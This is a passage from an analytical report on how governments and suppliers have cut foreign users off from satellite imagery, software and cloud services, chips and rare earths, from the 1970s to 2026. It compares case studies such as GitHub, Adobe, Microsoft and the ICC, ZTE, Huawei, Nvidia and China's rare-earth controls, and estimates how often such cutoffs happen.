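The hold was also not aimed at foreigners. Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, told investors in June that "all our core customers" still received images of the area immediately and that the hold applied to publication. Media clients received images case by case. Marshall had reason to play down the restriction, because competitors were using it as a selling point. But if his description is accurate, a foreign defence ministry with a large contract could have kept its access while American newspapers lost theirs.

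Planet never announced a clear end to the restriction. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that the company had restored its Middle East imagery. But in late November, Militarnyi described the restoration as partial and said access had been restricted for much of the year. It also reported that the limits had spread beyond American bases and troops to places such as Gaza and southern Lebanon.

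### Who went without the pictures

The stated purpose was to stop Iran from using the images to choose targets. Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used any American vendor's images, and Iran had other sources. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with satellite imagery. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the Office of Space Commerce, said competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the same places once American firms stopped.

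Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted that commercial images could help an enemy aim, but he thought a two-week delay solved that problem. He suspected that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassment.

Journalists and aid groups found slower, lower-resolution substitutes. In May the *Washington Post* documented damage to 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. Its reporters started with 128 images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published and checked 109 of them against pictures from Copernicus, the European Union's free Earth-observation programme (Kelevitch 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*).

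European officials then restricted their images too. By July the EU had delayed imagery of the Gulf of Oman after a formal diplomatic request from Washington, Kelevitch writes. A customer who switches to a second supplier may therefore still depend on the first supplier's government. On 5 November the EU said it was limiting the release of its Middle East images to protect European interests against possible threats, according to AFP's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). The next day, Libnanews' *Images satellites* (2026) reported that an investigation had documented a 24-hour delay for Gaza and the West Bank. A day's delay makes the images less useful without ending access, much as deliberate errors once made GPS less accurate.

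Gulf states have begun looking for sources of satellite imagery that the US government cannot cut off. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites, but it built them in partnership with a Finnish company, and Finland applies EU export controls. Kelevitch concludes that the Gulf states have replaced dependence on one foreign supplier with dependence on another.

### Counting what the formal record leaves out

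| Fact | Afghanistan, 2001 | Ukraine, 2025 | Middle East, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The American operator of Ikonos | NGA's portal, with Maxar handling the accounts | Planet Labs, United States |
| Users hit | Other buyers of Ikonos images of Afghanistan | Ukrainian account holders | Mainly media and researchers, American and foreign |
| Legal tool | Exclusive purchase | Decision about the government's own portal | None known; a government request |
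| Trigger | Start of the war | Pause in American aid and intelligence | War with Iran; officially, fear that Iran would use images for targeting |
| Notice | None known | None known | None known for the April hold, which was backdated |
| Duration | About two months | About five days | From March 2026; still partly in force in November |
| Ending | The purchase arrangement ended | Full return a day after talks | Partial return, reported from July |

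Images from the Ikonos satellite went on sale around 2000, so by late 2026 foreigners had had access to sharp American satellite images for about 26 years. There were no shutter-control orders in that time. There was one supplier-side cutoff, the Ukrainian suspension, which is a rate of about 4% a year. If we also count the 2001 purchase and the 2026 request, which had much the same effect on users, there were three, or about 12% a year.

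A lawyer assessing the risk of a formal order should start from the rate of zero, and a newsroom that needs pictures of the next war from the 12%. Even 12% is probably too low for the newsroom, because all three episodes happened during wars and the 26 years include long stretches when the United States had little reason to hide anything. The figure also includes only requests that became public. Planet told its customers about the April 2026 request, but a company could comply with the next one and describe the change as its own policy. An AI company could do the same with an informal request.

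## How do sanctions cut people off from software and cloud services?

Planet Labs withheld its Middle East images because officials asked it to. Sanctions, by contrast, are binding, but they rarely mention software, so each supplier has to work out which accounts to close. Several of the best-known cutoffs since 2019 were therefore company decisions or late compliance with old rules. The clearest examples of sudden cutoffs affected a few named people and organisations.

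### From the order to the dead account

Sanctions can target a whole place or a particular person or organisation. The American embargo on Iran covers nearly everyone who lives there, while a *designation* adds one person or organisation to a list. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the American list. Americans must freeze the property of anyone on it and may not supply them with services. The same rules apply to any company at least half owned by listed people, even if OFAC has never listed the company itself. Huawei lost its Google services under export controls, which are separate from sanctions.

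The supplier's lawyers then decide what the order covers, though its wording is often unclear. The United States has sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC), the war-crimes tribunal in The Hague. In *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, Zoé Paris, who works for a coalition of groups that support the court, told the news site Justice Info that they ask themselves daily what "material support" and "providing services" mean.

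Next, the supplier checks which of its customers the sanctions cover. For a designation, it compares customers' names and owners with the list. For an embargo, it looks for signs of where customers are. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, relied on internet addresses and payment history, among other clues, and said it did not use nationality, according to TechSpot's *GitHub confirms it has blocked developers in Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea*. An internet address shows where a connection comes from, so screening by address can block someone who is only visiting an embargoed country and miss a resident who connects through a foreign server.

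A supplier can easily cut off an online service by closing the customer's account, because the service runs on the supplier's own computers. Encryption programs already installed in Belarus kept working in 2022, but a customer whose online account is closed loses the service at once, and often the files stored there. Subscriptions have made installed software easier to cut off too. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, moved to subscriptions in 2013, and by 2019 it no longer sold a permanent licence for any of its apps (The Next Web, 2019).

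Sometimes the government then restores service with a *sanctions licence*, which permits something the order otherwise forbids. A specific licence goes to one firm that applied for it, and a general licence covers anyone who meets its terms.

### GitHub in Iran, Syria and Crimea

On 25 July 2019, GitHub began limiting accounts linked to Iran and several other places under American sanctions, according to Al Jazeera's *Locked out*. Three days later its chief executive, Nat Friedman, wrote in posts that GeekWire reproduced that the new limits applied to private code and paid accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea. Public projects stayed open to everyone.

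Users got no warning. TechSpot reported that one Russian developer living in Crimea could not download or back up his data. Almost the only way around the block was to make private code public so that someone could copy it.

Iranian developers waited more than 17 months to regain full access to GitHub. In January 2021 GitHub announced that it had obtained an American licence covering all its services in Iran, free and paid, according to The Next Web's *GitHub is back in action in Iran again after months* (2021). GitHub was still seeking similar licences for Crimea and Syria, according to Slashdot's *GitHub Secures License To Operate In Iran* (2021). The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021) welcomed the licence because activists and dissidents especially need secure internet services.

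Friedman said GitHub had tried to do "no more than what is required by the law". The licence is some evidence for this, since a firm does not need permission to do something already legal, although a cautious firm might ask anyway. But no new embargo explains the date, because the United States had been sanctioning all three places for years.

The case does not meet the definition of a sudden revocation. Either the old sanctions already forbade these accounts, so their users had no lawful access to lose, or the sanctions allowed them and GitHub chose to close them.

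### Adobe's three weeks' warning to Venezuela

On 5 August 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13884 to pressure Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Two months later Adobe told its Venezuelan customers that it would deactivate their accounts to comply with the order, and that they had until 28 October to download their files. It also said the order prevented it from giving refunds, according to MSPoweruser's *Adobe deactivates all the accounts in Venezuela*.

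Adobe read the order as prohibiting almost all transactions between American companies and people in Venezuela. Engadget (2019) reported that others thought Adobe had misread the order, which they saw as aimed at the Venezuelan government, not ordinary citizens. Adobe's reading also changed within days. By 9 October it was promising refunds to customers who had bought from it directly, and it had exempted Behance, its site for displaying creative work, according to a statement in PetaPixel (2019).

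The US government then gave Adobe a licence to keep serving Venezuela, and Adobe had announced the licence by 29 October. The company offered customers 90 days free and promised to restore any lost access within a week. Most Venezuelan users probably never lost access. Because the order targeted the Venezuelan government, the shutdown is best classed as a company withdrawal that Adobe called off.

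### Why firms cut more than the law requires

Lawyers call this *over-compliance*, and it usually makes sense for the firm. An American company that serves a sanctioned ICC official risks a fine of $1 million, and its staff risk up to 20 years in prison. Suppose a customer pays $200 a year and the firm puts the chance of a $1 million fine for keeping the account at one in 1,000. The expected loss is $1,000, five times the revenue. The firm doesn't count the customer's losses, so it closes the account even though it would almost certainly not be fined for keeping it.

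The difficulty of screening customers also pushes companies toward broader cutoffs. Adobe could presumably tell which customers lived in Venezuela far more easily than which worked for the government. Similarly, in June 2026 Anthropic switched its models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality.

Foreign firms also go further than sanctions require, because they need American banks, suppliers and customers. In September 2026 the Dutch company ProcoliX, which provides cloud services and secure email, ended its contracts with the International Criminal Court (ICC) because it feared American sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026). The United States had not yet sanctioned the court itself. Dutch ministers had told parliament in December 2025 that they were talking to the court's suppliers to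 keep them from withdrawing.

A government that wants to isolate someone has little reason to clear up the confusion. Benjamin Thorne, who teaches criminal law at the University of Reading, told Justice Info that the ICC sanctions were partly designed to spread uncertainty and panic inside the court. If he is right, the government intended some over-compliance, even though no official has to require it.

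### Russia: companies left first, and the bans came later

Western software firms began pulling out of Russia within days of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. On 2 March, Oracle suspended its operations there and SAP stopped selling. Microsoft suspended new sales two days later, and Amazon's cloud business soon stopped accepting new customers from Russia and Belarus.

No general ban on business software required these closures, though a few were compulsory because sanctions covered some customers, such as the big state banks, and the new export rules covered some products. But a private Russian retailer could no longer buy Microsoft's software because Microsoft had chosen to stop selling it in Russia. Many existing customers kept their subscriptions, because several of the firms had stopped only new sales.

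The bans came almost two years later. On 18 December 2023 the European Union prohibited the supply of business-management and industrial-design software to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia. It gave suppliers until 20 March 2024 to wind up existing contracts. On 12 June 2024 the US Treasury banned IT consultancy for anyone in Russia, and support and cloud services for the same kinds of software, with effect from 12 September.

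The European and American bans were both government orders that ended access Russian companies still had. But neither was sudden, because the European ban took effect after 93 days' notice and the American one after 92.

Customers could still get much less warning than the law allowed. The Russian reseller Softline told clients only in mid-March 2024 that Microsoft would close their cloud products on the 20th, a date Microsoft then moved to the end of the month. Microsoft had used up most of the notice period before its customers heard anything. Similarly, Adobe took 63 days to tell its customers how it interpreted the Venezuela order. Forecasts of how long users will have to react should therefore start from the supplier's announcement.

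### The prosecutor's email

On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions by executive order on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In May the Associated Press, citing ICC staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Microsoft had not responded to a request for comment.

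Microsoft (2025) responded in a statement on 28 May that it had been in touch with the ICC since February, throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Brad Smith, the company's president, repeated the denial to journalists in June, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

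The two versions of events conflict less than the headlines suggested. Microsoft denied cutting off the court, which was not under sanctions at the time, but accepted that an official had lost his account. The versions differ over who decided to cut him off.

In February 2026, the British Parliament's Business and Trade Committee pressed Microsoft on Khan's loss of access (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Hugh Milward, a vice-president of the company, said it was "the ICC's decision to terminate and respond to that sanction". When an MP suggested that Microsoft had had to follow the sanction, he replied "We did", then said that the court can switch its own users on and off. Charlie Maynard, another committee member, thought the distinction made little difference because Khan had been doing his job and had still been cut off.

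For counting purposes, Maynard is right. The order named Khan and barred American companies from supplying him with technology. Either Microsoft closed the account to comply with it, or the court closed the account so that Microsoft would not have to. Either way, a binding government order caused the loss, so this counts as a supplier-side cutoff.

The loss came at some point in the 98 days between the order and the news report, but neither side has published the date, so it is harder to say how sudden it was. Microsoft may have had more discretion than the sanction's wording implies. It told the *New York Times* in June 2025 that it had since changed its policy, according to a summary of Satariano and Smialek (2025).

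The United States sanctioned the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost in August 2025 over her part in a case about alleged abuses by American troops in Afghanistan. Her Amazon account, credit card and Microsoft-hosted email stopped working, according to *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions* (Whittaker, 2026).

### Nayara's two days without Microsoft

Nayara Energy runs a refinery at Vadinar, in western India, that has about 8% of the country's refining capacity. The Russian oil company Rosneft is a major shareholder. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025 as part of a package against Russia.

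Microsoft cut off Nayara's services on Monday 28 July, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. Nayara announced the same day that it was suing in the Delhi High Court, and the court issued notice on the petition. The speed of the lawsuit suggests the trouble may have started earlier. Microsoft restored the services by Wednesday 30 July, just before the hearing, so Nayara lost access for about two days based on the published dates.

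In a statement that S&P Global quoted, Nayara complained that Microsoft had acted on a "unilateral interpretation" of the EU sanctions. Nayara said it had paid in full for its licences and could not reach its own data. Microsoft said little about its legal reasoning. When it restored service, it said it was talking to the EU about "service continuity", according to IANS's *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025).

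Microsoft had some reason to worry that supplying Nayara would breach EU sanctions, which forbid giving a listed company economic resources and bind firms that do even part of the relevant business in Europe. But Nayara was an Indian company buying from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, so it was debatable whether European law applied at all.

The court never settled the point. Nayara said the judges had disposed of its petition in its favour, and WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) described the outcome as a ruling for the refiner. But by then Microsoft had already given Nayara what it was asking for.

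On balance, the company chose to withdraw the service under legal pressure. EU sanctions were still in place when it restored the service, and neither side mentioned a licence, which suggests that the sanctions had not clearly required the cutoff. Even if they had, the case would not fit well among supplier-side cutoffs, because the order would have come from neither the supplier's government nor the customer's. An Indian firm that buys American software may also have to keep track of European law.

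Nayara said the interruption had not disrupted its business. The sanctions hurt it more in other ways. It had to cut back refining because it was short of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

Two months later, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for another foreign customer, Israel's defence ministry, though no sanctions were involved. It did so after finding evidence that supported parts of a report in *The Guardian*. Microsoft (2025) said it was enforcing its own terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

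### An Italian web host and a whole court in 2026

Autistici/Inventati hosted websites and email for activists from Italy for about 25 years. In August 2026 the United States designated it a terrorist organisation on the grounds that it supported the anti-fascist movement antifa. Whittaker dates the designation to September, but OFAC issued a licence for winding down dealings with the host on 26 August, according to *August 26, 2026* (2026), a post on the sanctions blog Mr. Sanctions.

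Within days Autistici/Inventati had lost its donations and its .org address, which depends on an American registry. Its Italian bank froze its account, explaining that refusing would have endangered the bank, and condemned the sanctions as political. On 6 September, 11 days after the licence, the host announced that it was shutting down, and thousands of websites went offline with it.

The loss of the address was a sudden cutoff by a supplier, because the designation required American firms to stop dealing with the host. The website owners lost an Italian service, although no American order had required them to stop using it. They depended on an American supplier that most of them had probably never thought about.

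The United States then sanctioned the ICC itself on 9 October. It gave American businesses six months to end their ties with the court, according to Quell's *'Piece by piece'* (2026). But OFAC issued several general licences the same day, including one for telecommunications and enterprise software (Mr. Sanctions, *October 9, 2026*, 2026). That licence allows American IT firms to keep supplying and maintaining the court's software, with no end date, according to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was relaying a Dutch newspaper, but its account fits the licence's title.

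The ICC got a licence before it had lost anything, whereas Iranian programmers had waited 17 months for one. The court could still lose access, since OFAC can withdraw a licence as easily as it grants one. In October 2025 the court had already confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, a German open-source product. In September 2026 it decided to give up every IT system from companies under American jurisdiction, according to CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026).

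Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026) reported on 24 September that Microsoft had stopped working with the International Criminal Court, but the claim rests on a single defence lawyer quoted by the Russian news agency TASS. If this is true, Microsoft withdrew by choice, because the order against the court was still two weeks away.

### Which cases count

| Case | Supplier and users hit | Legal tool and trigger | Notice | Duration and ending | Who decided |
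|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, 2019 | GitHub (US); users in Iran, Syria and Crimea | Long-standing US embargoes; no known new trigger | None | Over 17 months for Iran, ended by licence; Syria and Crimea still waiting then | Unclear, but not a sudden revocation either way |
| Adobe, 2019 | Adobe (US); customers in Venezuela | US order against the Maduro government | About three weeks | Little or no loss; licence by 29 October | Company |
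| Russia, 2022 | Oracle, SAP, Microsoft and others; mainly new customers | Mostly none; invasion of Ukraine | Little or none | Largely overtaken by the later bans | Mostly companies |
| Russia, 2024 | EU and US software firms; Russian government and companies | EU and US sanctions over the war | 93 and 92 days | No general restoration known | Governments, but not suddenly |
| Khan, 2025 | Microsoft (US); one ICC official | US designation; officially, the court's actions against the US and Israel | Unknown, at most 98 days | No restoration known | Government |
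| Nayara, 2025 | Microsoft (US); one Indian refiner | EU sanctions over Russian oil | None known; ten days after the sanctions | About two days; restored before a court hearing | Company |
| Autistici/Inventati, 2026 | American registry; one Italian host and its users | US terrorism designation; alleged support for antifa | Days | Permanent; the host closed | Government |
| ICC, 2026 | American firms; the whole court | US designation; dispute over the court's investigations | Six months | Software licensed from the first day | Government, but no software cutoff yet |

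Of the eight rows, only Autistici/Inventati is clearly a sudden government cutoff, and Khan probably is too. Both were designations, which should be counted separately because OFAC's list holds thousands of names and American firms must stop serving each new one almost at once. Adding them all to the total would make sudden revocation look like a weekly event. That is accurate for people the United States is likely to sanction, but badly misleading for an ordinary business in a friendly country.

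For that business, it is more useful to count how often a sanctions order has cut a whole country off from mainstream software within 30 days. That happened in none of these eight cases. Russia came closest, but the sanctioning governments gave three months' notice, after many suppliers had already stopped selling.

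## How have export licences been used to stop chips, design software and materials?

A new licence requirement can stop supply on the day it takes effect, even if the government later approves every sale. The exporter cannot legally ship without a licence, so it suspends deliveries and applies for one. Officials can approve the application, refuse it or leave it unanswered, and the customer receives nothing until they approve it.

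The damage depends on how long the wait for a licence is and how much the customer has in stock. China's commerce ministry has 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide on a dual-use application. If it takes the full nine weeks, a carmaker with six weeks' supply of Chinese magnets would have to stop production for three weeks, even if the ministry then approves the application.

### Nuclear fuel for India after 1974

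India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had given it. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation immediately, and its foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, said that trust between the two countries was gone, according to The Statesman.

India knew what might trigger a cutoff, but not when it would come. In October 1971 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had written to Indira Gandhi that Canada would reassess their agreement if India used Canadian material for a nuclear device, according to a chronology by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2011). Canada formally ended the relationship in May 1976, after talks on stricter safeguards failed, as Martin recounts in *Canadian Nuclear Cooperation with India & Pakistan*. The freeze lasted 36 years, until the two countries signed a new nuclear deal, according to DNA, an Indian newspaper.

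The United States took more than six years to reach the same point. American firms had built two reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, and the United States supplied their fuel under a 1963 agreement. A 1978 law barred nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspection, which India refused to do. But the law had a grace period, and India applied for two more fuel shipments, in September 1978 and August 1979.

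The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which issues these licences, decided in May 1980 that it could not approve the applications, the older of which had been waiting for 20 months. President Carter overruled the commission in June and authorised nearly 40 tonnes of uranium. Congress could block the shipment only if both chambers voted to do so. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block it, but the Senate let it go ahead by 48 to 46, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

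Opponents argued that approving the export would reward a country that had tested a bomb and rejected inspections. Carter (1980), in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, replied that the United States would lose its remaining control if it refused. India could claim that the Americans had broken the agreement and feel free to reprocess the used fuel, which would yield plutonium.

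American nuclear exports to India stopped after 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. France began supplying the Tarapur plant in 1982, China and Russia did so later, and the United States reopened nuclear trade with India in 2008. Unlike Canada's suspension, the American one was not a sudden cutoff by the supplier, but India's 20-month wait shows that an unanswered application can hold up supply without a refusal.

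Canada gained more by threatening to cut off other customers than by cutting off India. It would supply uranium to Italy and reactors to South Korea only if they ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, finds that this pressure helped persuade both countries to ratify. India, already cut off, never joined. This comparison somewhat overstates how well threats work, because Italy and South Korea had already signed the treaty, while India had always rejected it.

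### ZTE and Huawei

On 15 April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies for seven years from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. The year before, ZTE had admitted illegal sales to Iran, and Commerce now found that the company had lied about disciplining the staff responsible. Commerce used a *denial order*, which is harsher than a licence requirement because it forbids the company to take part in almost any deal covered by American export rules.

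ZTE could not build its products without American chips. On 9 May, 24 days after the order, it announced that its main operations had stopped. Four days later, President Trump wrote that he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get ZTE back into business, and that too many jobs in China had been lost. Commerce lifted the order on 13 July, after 89 days, once ZTE had paid a $1 billion fine, put $400 million in escrow and replaced its board.

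Huawei, ZTE's larger rival, never got such a deal. Commerce announced on 15 May 2019 that it was adding the company to the Entity List, effective the next day. Within days Google suspended any business with Huawei that went beyond open-source code. On 20 May Commerce issued a temporary general licence that allowed updates for phones already on the market, so their owners kept Google's apps. Later models, starting with the Mate 30 that September, came without them. Commerce renewed the temporary licence several times and let it expire in August 2020.

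Trump suggested in May 2019 that a trade deal might include Huawei, but the deal he signed the following January left it out. In May 2020 Commerce extended the controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools. It gave factories 120 days to deliver chips already in production, and Huawei used the time to build up stocks. In May 2024 Commerce revoked some of the licences it had granted under the tightened rules, which had let American firms continue to sell chips to Huawei.

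### Japan's chip chemicals

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced tighter controls on three chemicals that South Korean factories needed to make chips and displays. From 4 July, Japanese exporters had to get a separate licence for each contract instead of using a general licence that covered many shipments. Japan cited a loss of trust and problems with South Korea's export controls. Most observers saw the move as retaliation for South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers.

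Japan approved a first shipment in early August, but its exports of hydrogen fluoride, a gas used to etch and clean chips, fell to zero that month. South Korean chip production continued. Samsung and SK Hynix drew on their stocks, looked for other suppliers and helped Korean firms make substitutes.

Japan lifted the special controls in March 2023, three years and eight months after imposing them. South Korea had just announced that it would compensate the labourers through a Korean foundation, and it dropped its complaint at the World Trade Organization. The interruption in trade had lasted only months. Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea were still about 99% lower in September 2019 than a year earlier, and recovered only towards the end of 2019.

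### Letters that stopped chips and design software for China

The broad American controls on AI chips began with private letters. On 26 August 2022 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. These were its most powerful chips for training AI models, and Chinese customers had been buying the A100 for about two years. Commerce issued a public rule on 7 October, which took effect in stages over the next two weeks. From 12 October the rule barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and equipment suppliers quickly pulled their American staff out. Samsung and SK Hynix, which run large plants in China, received one-year exemptions.

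Nvidia responded with weaker chips that fell just under the limits. On 17 October 2023, Commerce issued a rule that changed the limits with 30 days' notice, but six days later it told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied to its main data-centre chips immediately. So even a published grace period may be unsafe to rely on.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, lasted longer. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that the H20 now needed a licence too, because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. On 14 July, 96 days later, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences. The government issued the first ones in August and demanded 15% of the revenue in return.

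By the time the US government reopened the trade, Chinese officials no longer wanted the chips. Regulators told local companies to stop buying Nvidia's China-specific models, and customs officers began strict inspections at major ports, according to *Financial Times* reporting relayed by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

Commerce used letters again in late May 2025, this time to stop *electronic design automation* software, which engineers use to lay out and test chips. Cadence received its letter on 23 May and Synopsys on 29 May. Siemens, the third big supplier, was also affected. Synopsys halted sales and services in China. The government withdrew the licence requirement on 2 July, 40 days after the first letter.

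The letters came while the United States was accusing China of delaying rare-earth exports. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) dates the software controls, along with temporary limits on aircraft parts, to around the time of trade talks in London. After those talks, China agreed to speed up its rare-earth licences, and the United States lifted its restrictions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later linked the resumption of H20 chip sales to the same deal.

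### China's rare earths, from 2010 to 2025

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into powerful magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. China first gained a reputation for using rare earths to put pressure on other countries in September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with Japanese coastguard ships near disputed islands.

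Japanese traders reported that Chinese shipments stopped that month and recovered only in November. China denied imposing an embargo, and nobody has produced an order for one. Some later analyses of Japanese import figures found no clear drop that matched the reports, and China had already cut its export quotas for all countries that summer. The episode is therefore a possible cutoff rather than a confirmed one.

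On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets containing them. The requirement took effect immediately and applied to exports to every country. In May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford briefly closed a Chicago factory for lack of magnets.

China also tried to control what its customers did with its rare earths. South Korean media reported that it sent letters telling Korean manufacturers not to supply American military contractors with equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths. Geopolitechs compares these to American is-informed letters.

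The April controls remain in force but have become less disruptive. China began issuing general licences in late 2025, and the European Commission confirmed that some European companies had received them. SIPRI notes reports that China was applying the controls selectively, so a buyer's access may depend on its government's relations with Beijing.

On 3 December 2024, a day after new American chip controls, China imposed an outright ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as industrial diamond. Gallium and germanium are used in specialised chips and military sensors. China suspended the ban about 11 months later.

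### The October 2025 controls and their two-month extensions

On 9 October 2025 China announced its widest controls yet, adding five more rare earths, battery materials and industrial diamonds, and extending the rules to goods made abroad. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export a magnet if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value, compared with the usual American threshold of 25%. Beijing would also review case by case any licence application linked to advanced chips or to AI research with potential military uses.

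China said the United States had provoked this with a rule of 29 September that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Trump responded by threatening an extra 100% tariff and controls on "critical software".

Very little of the Chinese package took effect, so most of it counts as an attempt. The controls on technology and on Chinese-made rare-earth items applied immediately, but those on the five new metals and on batteries were due on 8 November, and those on most foreign-made goods on 1 December. Trump and Xi reached a truce in South Korea at the end of October, and on 7 November China suspended the measures for a year.

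When the one-year suspension ran out, China extended it by only two months. It announced on 9 November 2026 that the pause would last until 10 January 2027 and gave no other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The two governments were still negotiating a longer trade deal, and Trump was due to visit Shenzhen for a summit later in November.

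The suspension of the gallium and germanium ban followed the same pattern. It was due to end on 27 November (Wang 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*), but on 24 November China extended it to 27 January. The part of the 2024 order that bans all dual-use exports to American military users has stayed in force throughout.

A Chinese trade researcher quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called the extension a sign of goodwill. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) calls its short length a reminder that China can cut off supply. Both readings are plausible. The bigger problem for buyers is timing, since China announced the rare-earth extension one day before the deadline. If it waits as long in January and decides not to extend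 again, buyers will get one day's notice of the decision, despite having known the deadline for two months.

### Chinese listings in 2026

China continued to cut off individual companies despite the truce. Its export control list works much like the American Entity List, but it generally forbids supply and lets exporters apply for permission only in special circumstances. It also bars foreign firms from passing on Chinese goods to listed companies.

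China had already put 28 American companies on its export control list in January 2025. Its first target in 2026 was Japan, whose prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had angered Beijing with remarks about Taiwan. In January China banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users. On 24 February it added 20 Japanese organisations to the list, effective the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce adopted export control order including 20 Japanese entities*. It put another 20, including the carmaker Subaru, on a watch list for buyers when officials could not verify how they used Chinese goods.

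In April China also listed seven European organisations, officially over arms sales to Taiwan, though the EU had sanctioned Chinese firms one day earlier. In June it listed ten American companies and ordered exporters to stop any deliveries under way (Thomson Reuters, *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list*, 2026). Most were defence or drone firms, but the list also included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build a rare-earth industry outside China. Beijing was therefore using its control of the supply chain against potential competitors.

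On 24 July China listed 14 more European organisations, including universities, after the EU sanctioned 14 from China and Hong Kong. The law firm CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities* calls this a reciprocal action. In August China tightened its review of drone parts bound for the United States, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026).

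These four rounds cut off 51 organisations without notice. Like American sanctions designations, they should be counted separately from controls on a whole country.

### Which cutoffs governments traded away

| Case | Legal tool and trigger | Ordered; took effect | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada to India | Suspended cooperation; nuclear test | May 1974; at once | New agreement after 36 years |
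| US to India | 1978 law; refusal of full inspections | March 1978; after 1980 | Trade reopened in 2008 |
| US to ZTE | Denial order; false statements | 15 April 2018; same day | Lifted 13 July 2018 in a settlement |
| US to Huawei | Entity List; national security | 15 May 2019; next day | Tightened in 2020 and 2024 |
| Japan to South Korea | Individual licences; officially, lost trust | 1 July 2019; 4 July | Lifted March 2023 |
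| US to China, AI chips | Letters, then a rule; military use | 26 August and 7 October 2022; at once to 21 October | Tightened in 2023; partly eased since |
| China to US, gallium and others | Ban; US chip controls | 3 December 2024; same day | Suspended since November 2025 |
| China to all, seven rare earths | Licences; US tariffs | 4 April 2025; same day | Still in force, with some general licences |
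| US to China, H20 | Letter; supercomputer risk | 9 April 2025; same day | Licences promised 14 July 2025 |
| US to China, design software | Letters; rare-earth dispute | 23–29 May 2025; on receipt | Withdrawn 2 July 2025 |
| China to all, October controls | Licences; US ownership rule | 9 October 2025; at once to 1 December | Suspended 7 November 2025 |
| China to listed firms | Control list; disputes with Japan, the US and the EU | February–July 2026; at once | No general removal known |

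The official reason for a cutoff is a poor guide to whether a government will bargain it away. Commerce punished ZTE for breaking the law and stopped the H20 on security grounds, yet Trump bargained over both. The fact that a cutoff began during a trade dispute does not reliably show that it is negotiable either. Commerce listed Huawei days after trade talks had broken down, and the restrictions only got stricter.

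China's leverage explains the pattern in 2025 better. Once American factories were short of magnets, the United States had an urgent reason to make concessions, and it reversed two chip-related cutoffs within about three months. It had no comparable reason in 2022. It conceded more in December 2025, when Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue.

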